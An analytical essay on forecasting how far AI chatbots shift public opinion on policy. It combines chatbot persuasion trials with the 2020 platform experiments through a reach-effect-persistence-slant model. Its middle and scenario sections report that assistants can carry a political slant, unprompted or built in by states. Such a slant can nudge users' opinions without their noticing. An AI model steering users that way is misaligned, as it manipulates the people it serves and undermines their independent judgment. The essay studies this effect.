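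Whether a finding about feeds carries over to AI conversations can depend on which outcome a forecaster wants to predict. Argyle and colleagues found that moving people's policy views closer to their opponents' did not reliably increase "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to see opposing views as reasonable and worthy of respect. A medium can therefore change what people think about a policy without changing how they feel about the other side, so a null result for affective polarization is weak evidence about policy opinions. For votes between famous candidates, however, the platform trials and the AI experiments both found small effects, so forecasters can reasonably use one to check the other.

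### How closely ordinary use resembles the trials

The closest AI equivalent of the 2020 experiments is a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants to keep people from switching. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial tests ordinary use, not companionship or persuasion. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person.

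The reported results do not cover political opinion, but they show what a political version of the study would have to consider. Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. If people do the same with political questions, an assistant's effect on opinion comes from the difference between its answer and the one a friend would have given. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin recommends always asking "Compared to what?", and here the comparison could change even the direction of the effect. A balanced answer might moderate someone whose friends all agree with each other, but change nothing for someone who would have found the same facts with a search engine. The second case may be common. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversational AI raises political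 knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches.

The trial's *P* value for loneliness implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. With the same precision for policy opinions, the trial could probably have detected a shift as large as the one on X, but matching the Facebook trial's limit of 0.04 SD would take about five times as many people, or roughly 3,000. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, whatever their daily use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become a bigger part of people's routines over time. If that explains the difference, early trials could underestimate the effects of years of use, but long-term users may differ in other ways.

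This assumes that the assistant is balanced, which accuracy alone does not guarantee. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and reports that they can occur even when the information is accurate. For example, every sentence in a summary of a strike can be true while the summary gives more space to the workers' grievances than to the harm to everyone else.

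If many such choices favor the same side, ordinary use exposes people to little politics, as a feed does, but pushes them consistently in one direction, as a campaign chatbot does. The 2020 trials are then a reasonable guide to how little politics most people take in, but not to whether the effects cancel out. Fox News is a better comparison for that, although its viewers chose a channel with a known slant, while most people use an assistant for help with something other than politics.

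Governments could also create such a slant on purpose. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues otherwise expect AI to change public opinion little, but they warn that states that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it. Where the state also controls the press, users would hear few rival messages and have little reason to notice the slant. An experiment on Americans in autumn 2020, when political information was everywhere, is a poor guide to what would happen in such a country.

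## A worked forecast that combines both kinds of evidence

A forecaster can make a bottom-up estimate of AI's effect on public opinion by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of people who have such conversations. For a top-down estimate, the forecaster can start with the near-zero results of the 2020 trials and widen the range to allow for the differences between Facebook and AI. Both estimates are for opinion on a single policy, and conversions to standard deviations assume an SD of 25 points.

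### From one conversation to a whole population

The estimate from below has four inputs:

population shift = reach × effect per conversation × persistence × net slant

Net slant is the share of persuasion that the other side does not cancel:

net slant = (persuasion one way − persuasion the other way) ÷ all persuasion

If 60% of the persuasion favors a policy and 40% opposes it, the net slant is 0.2. If all of it points the same way, the net slant is 1.

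Economists use a similar equation in reverse to estimate how persuasive a message was. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, divides the observed change in behavior by the share of people who could have been exposed. The same data imply that the rhetoric persuaded 0.94% of those exposed if everyone was exposed, but 9.45% if only a tenth were, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed reach.

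For a worked case, assume that 20% of adults discuss a policy with an AI that argues for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found an immediate effect of 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points, or 14.7%, remained after five to ten months. Before any cancellation, the shift is

0.20 × 12.9 × 0.147 × 1 ≈ 0.38 points

or 0.015 SD. With a net slant of 0.2 it would be 0.08 points.

The 20% is probably too high. Between 8% and 44% of Americans say in surveys that they use chatbots for politics, depending on the question, but few of these users will have discussed any particular policy with one.

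The formula also assumes that the people AI reaches are as easy to persuade as the people in the experiments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In that study, American voters discussed policy issues with AI models, and the persuasive effects did not depend on how much news the voters followed, how interested they were in politics or how familiar they were with AI.

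### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input we know least about matters most. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their values in the worked case.

| Input | Range | Population shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.9% to 44% | 0.02 to 0.84 |
| Effect per conversation | 1.4 to 15.9 points | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Persistence | 3% to 26% | 0.08 to 0.67 |
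| Net slant | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.38 |

The lowest estimate of reach is the share of people who agreed to talk with a political chatbot for a dollar, and the highest is the share who ever use chatbots to learn about politics. The smallest effect comes from the Harris and Trump trial, and the largest is the estimate for a model optimized for persuasion with every method researchers tested.

Reach varies almost fiftyfold, while effect and persistence vary about tenfold. This fits the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The assistant's net slant is the only input that can reduce the shift to zero however large the others are, and it also determines whether opinion moves left or right.

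More capable models would raise the forecast only modestly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues project that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest in early 2025 would be 3.2 points more persuasive. Adding this to the 12.9 points raises the worked case from 0.38 to 0.47 points. Even this increase is uncertain, because the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained in their own ways.

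The value to use for persistence depends on how long after the conversation the opinion matters. A campaign needs an effect to last until election day, not for ten months. In the chatbot trial by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the effect on an index of three immigration questions remained after five weeks (0.206 of 0.363 scale points). On the single question about college tuition, closer to 40% remained, so persistence can differ considerably even within one trial.

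*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that did not fade. About 50 people talked with a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgments. On an index of persuasion, the gap between this chatbot and a neutral one was 0.107 right after the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about ±0.12 for the later gap, so the true effect could have faded almost completely. This is too little evidence to raise the estimate of persistence.

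Net slant is hard to measure because a model can be moderate on average without being moderate on any given subject. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Such a model's average slant would be near zero, although it might shift opinion strongly on each issue.

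The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, recommends repeatedly asking many models about a wide range of topics and recording their answers, which would show whether a model's positions had changed. To estimate a net slant from these answers, researchers would still have to weight each topic by how often people ask about it and test how much the answers persuade them.

### Repeated conversations

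The worked case counts one conversation per person, but people can return to the same subject many times. The simplest way to include this is to assume that effects fade at a constant rate and add up. If 14.7% remains after ten months, the share that survives each month is

0.147^(1/10) ≈ 0.826

With one conversation a month, the total just after each conversation would climb towards

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points

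Someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can move at most 50 points toward agreement. Even if people started at 26, everyone would end up in complete agreement with whatever the AI argued for, an effect that no known medium has.

The earlier follow-ups suggest that effects fade quickly at first and slowly later, so the constant rate is wrong. But even with a rate that slows, the effects of separate conversations can't simply be added together. If the last 1.9 points of each conversation's effect never faded, monthly conversations would add 23 points a year and move opinion to the end of the scale within five years. Effects must therefore saturate, meaning later conversations add less than earlier ones.

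A simple model of saturation sets a limit *L* on the lasting shift and lets each conversation close the same share of the remaining distance. If the first conversation leaves 1.9 points, then after *n* conversations

lasting shift = *L* × (1 − (1 − 1.9 ÷ *L*)ⁿ)

If the limit is 5 points, two conversations leave a change of 3.1 points and twelve leave almost 5. If the limit is 10, twelve leave 9.2. After a year of monthly conversations, the size of the change depends almost entirely on the limit.

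Nobody has measured this limit for AI. Five months of following progressive creators moved people by about 2.5 points, and seven weeks of X's algorithm moved users by about 3. If AI had a limit of 3 to 6 points, repetition would multiply the effect of one conversation by 1.6 to 3.

The actual change could be larger or smaller than this. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a personal relationship with them. But repetition can also tire people or put them off. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those who were unfavorable towards scientific authority found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support climate measures, while those who were favorable became more likely to support them.

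Baum and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure accumulation. They surveyed Americans about marijuana in three weekly waves in 2017. Participants read a Fox News article against legalization, an MSNBC article for it, or an article about grocery shopping. The researchers assigned 1,194 of them an article in each of the first two weeks, to compare people who read two partisan articles with people who read one.

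The study found no reliable evidence that two articles persuaded more than one, but the result is extremely imprecise. The effect of two Fox articles could be anywhere from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one, so the second article may have added nothing, multiplied the effect several times, or reversed it. Participants were split among nine combinations of articles, and no group had more than 148 people.

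Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a proper test would need. If the second Fox article worked as well as the first, the most efficient design would need 11,028 people and the original design 33,083. They expect the second article to have a weaker effect, which would require even more people.

These numbers are less discouraging for AI, because its immediate effects are larger. The required sample shrinks with the square of the effect. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.139 SD, while a conversation with AI moves it by 12.9 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.52 SD, so the leanest design would need about

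11,028 × (0.139 ÷ 0.52)² ≈ 800 people

If the second conversation added only half as much as the first, the test would take four times as many, or 3,200. Testing whether the lasting effect of 0.076 SD accumulates would take about 37,000. Controlling for people's earlier answers would lower all these figures, and dropout would raise them. Still, teams that have already run experiments on tens of thousands of people could easily test whether immediate effects accumulate.

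Many participants in the trials by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had several conversations, but each conversation within a study was on a different issue, so the trials do not settle the question. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, collected over several sessions per person, that researchers can use to study how persuasion changes over time.

### An estimate from the platform trials

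The estimate from above starts with Trump favorability in the 2020 Facebook trial, because this outcome can detect a movement towards one side. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook changed it by −0.013 SD (−0.030 to 0.005). Using Facebook therefore moved people by about 0.013 SD the other way. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is

(0.005 + 0.030) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.009 SD

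This describes the uncertainty about Facebook in 2020. To apply the result to AI, a forecaster has to add transfer uncertainty. The gap between the Meta and X results gives a rough estimate of it. X's algorithm moved opinions on issues by 0.12 SD, about 0.11 SD more than Facebook moved opinions of Trump. If the effects of different media vary around a common average, two chosen at random will typically differ by about 1.1 times the SD of that variation. The gap therefore suggests a transfer uncertainty of about 0.10 SD.

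A single gap between two platforms is a weak basis for the 0.10 figure. AI may differ from both platforms more than they differ from each other, which would make 0.10 too small. But part of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions and sampling error in the X experiment, which would make 0.10 too large.

Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares:

total uncertainty = √(0.009² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.1004 SD

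Statisticians define precision as 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty. It is about 12,300 (1 ÷ 0.009²) for Facebook in 2020 and about 99 (1 ÷ 0.1004²) for AI, lower by a factor of about 124. That factor would be 32 with a transfer uncertainty of 0.05 SD and almost 500 with 0.20 SD.

So a trial with nearly 20,000 participants provides about as much information about AI as a simple trial of AI with 200 people in each group. A larger Facebook trial would hardly help, because even eliminating sampling error would raise the precision only from 99 to 100.

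The 95% range for a person who uses AI is now −0.18 to 0.21 SD, or roughly −5 to 5 points. This is wide, but it rules out some predictions, such as the 74 points from simple addition, which would be 3 SD.

### Weighting the two estimates

To be comparable, both estimates should describe the effect on someone who uses the technology, before multiplying by reach. The lasting effect in the AI trials is 1.9 points, or 0.076 SD (0.016 to 0.132), with a standard error of 0.030. The Facebook estimate is 0.013 SD (−0.005 to 0.030).

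Even at face value, these estimates hardly conflict. Their intervals overlap, and the difference of 0.063 SD is only about two standard errors. AI and platform experiments seem to contradict each other mostly because people compare the immediate effects of AI with effects that Facebook users still showed after weeks.

The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, so that the more certain one counts for more. If *s* is an estimate's standard error and *τ* its transfer uncertainty, then

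weight *w* = 1 ÷ (*s*² + *τ*²)

combined estimate = (*w*₁ × estimate₁ + *w*₂ × estimate₂) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Transfer uncertainty applies to the AI trials too, because researchers paid the participants and had their full attention. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The size of the allowance for this is a guess, so the table includes several values.

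| Transfer uncertainty for Facebook | Transfer uncertainty for AI trials | Weight on Facebook | Combined effect per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 92% | 0.018 SD (0.5 points) |
| 0.10 SD | none | 8% | 0.071 SD (1.8 points) |
| 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD | 25% | 0.060 SD (1.5 points) |
| 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 52% | 0.043 SD (1.1 points) |

A forecaster who treats the Facebook trial as a direct measurement of AI gets the top row, where the 92% weight is clearly too high. The third row seems the most reasonable for a chatbot that argues for a policy, since the AI trials at least tested that kind of chatbot. It gives 1.5 points per user, with a range of about −1 to 4. At a reach of 20%, the population would move by 0.3 points, slightly less than in the worked case.

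This method assumes that the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but those from the AI trials are probably too high. The experts' median guess for video ads was that 14% of the effect would remain in real life. If the same were true for AI, 1.9 points would become 0.27. The reduction may be much smaller, though, because people who have chosen to ask an AI a question are probably more attentive than people waiting for an ad to finish.

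The platform result deserves more weight for opinions of a famous candidate, because the Facebook trial measured those opinions. The AI evidence also leads to nearly the same estimate. One chatbot moved support for Harris or Trump by about 0.035 SD, and if 26% of that effect lasted a month, about 0.01 SD would remain.

### Three scenarios

The ranges below are for the shift in average opinion on one policy question. An "A" marks an assumed number. The other numbers come from experiments, but applying them to everyday use is also an assumption. The repetition row gives the factor by which repeated conversations multiply the lasting effect.

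| | Balanced assistant | Campaign chatbot | Widely used slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach on this issue | 2% (A) to 20% (A) | 0.1% (A) to 1% | 5% (A) to 40% (A) |
| Immediate effect in points | 1 (A) to 3 (A) | 6 (A) to 13 | 3 (A) to 10 |
| Persistence | 15% | 15% to 57% | 15% |
| Net slant | 0 (A) to 0.2 (A) | 0.2 (A) to 1 (A) | 0.5 (A) to 1 (A) |
| Repetition | 1 (A) to 2 (A) | 1 (A) | 1 (A) to 3 (A) |
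| Population shift in points | 0 to 0.04 | almost 0 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| Population shift in SD | 0 to 0.001 | almost 0 to 0.003 | almost 0 to 0.07 |

These are not confidence intervals. The top of each range needs every input to be high at once, which is unlikely.

**A balanced assistant** should hardly move average opinion. When Aldahoul and colleagues let models converse naturally, they detected no persuasion, and their interval excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter. The 1 to 3 points in the table allow for individual changes in different directions that largely cancel out in the average. If a model has a strong position on a subject, its net slant could be above 0.2, and the assistant would then belong in the last column.

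**A campaign chatbot** has large effects on very few people. The lower figure of 6 points assumes that about half of the measured effect was politeness, and the 57% persistence applies if people vote about five weeks after the conversation. The shift would be even smaller for a candidate. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four times as much as typical political ads did in 2016 and 2020. At that ratio, an ad seen by 4% of voters would have the same total effect as a chatbot that debated 1% of them, and the ad's audience would be far easier to get.

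**A widely used slanted assistant** is the only scenario in which average opinion moves noticeably. The upper effect of 10 points comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who found that instructing a model to argue for one side moved people by more than 10 points compared with leaving it alone. A subtler slant would do less, and the 3 points are a guess. A middle case, with a reach of 15%, an effect of 5 points, a net slant of 0.8 and a repetition factor of 1.5, gives

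0.15 × 5 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 1.5 ≈ 0.14 points

The upper case of 1.8 points would require a lasting shift of 4.5 points, or 0.18 SD, in each user. That is 1.5 times the effect of X's algorithm and close to the upper limit of the widened platform estimate. It would also require two in five adults to discuss the same issue with assistants that lean the same way. Both conditions could hold in a country with one dominant assistant, but neither holds in the United States in 2026.

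People might resist the slant if they knew about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this with 2,144 people, using AI conversations meant to correct misconceptions. Telling people that the AI was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive (16 to 40%). If half of an assistant's users received such a warning and reacted this way, the average effect would fall by 14%, from 1.8 points to about 1.5. A public scandal might reduce the slant's influence more, because it could also drive users to another assistant.

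None of these figures is a forecast of votes. In petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the strategies from which people felt they had learned most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.85), but they found no such link between perceived learning and signing (−0.16). With only eight strategies, the second correlation is very uncertain. But a forecaster who wants to predict behavior should start with an experiment that measured behavior and replace the effect and persistence inputs with estimates for that behavior.

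### Published forecasts

In the closest published projection, Chen and colleagues expected that advertising a chatbot to 130 million Americans would produce 57,000 votes. This is 0.04% of the audience, which is within the range for a campaign chatbot.

They also projected 21,000 votes from a month of YouTube video ads, which could reach 42 million people. That figure assumes that only 1% of the ads' measured effect carries over to real life. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, it would be 294,000. The chatbot's projected 57,000 votes assume no such loss, and applying 14% would reduce them to about 8,000. With the same 14% for both methods, the chatbot would produce far fewer votes than the ads, mainly because so few people agree to talk with it.

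Public forecasting sites have asked a different question, about AI's ability to persuade. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), ten forecasters gave a 41% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" persuasion score before safeguards for one of its models by the end of 2025. Another eight Metaculus forecasters put it at 40%, with a range of 30 to 52%.

We would learn little about public opinion even from a correct answer. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI's rating of an earlier model, o1, for relying mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were. A high score would at best raise the estimated effect per conversation, which is not the most uncertain input. A more useful question is what share of adults will discuss a particular ballot measure with a chatbot before voting on it. That question is more useful because forecasters could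 settle it with an ordinary survey, and how many people chatbots reach is one of the largest gaps in the forecast.
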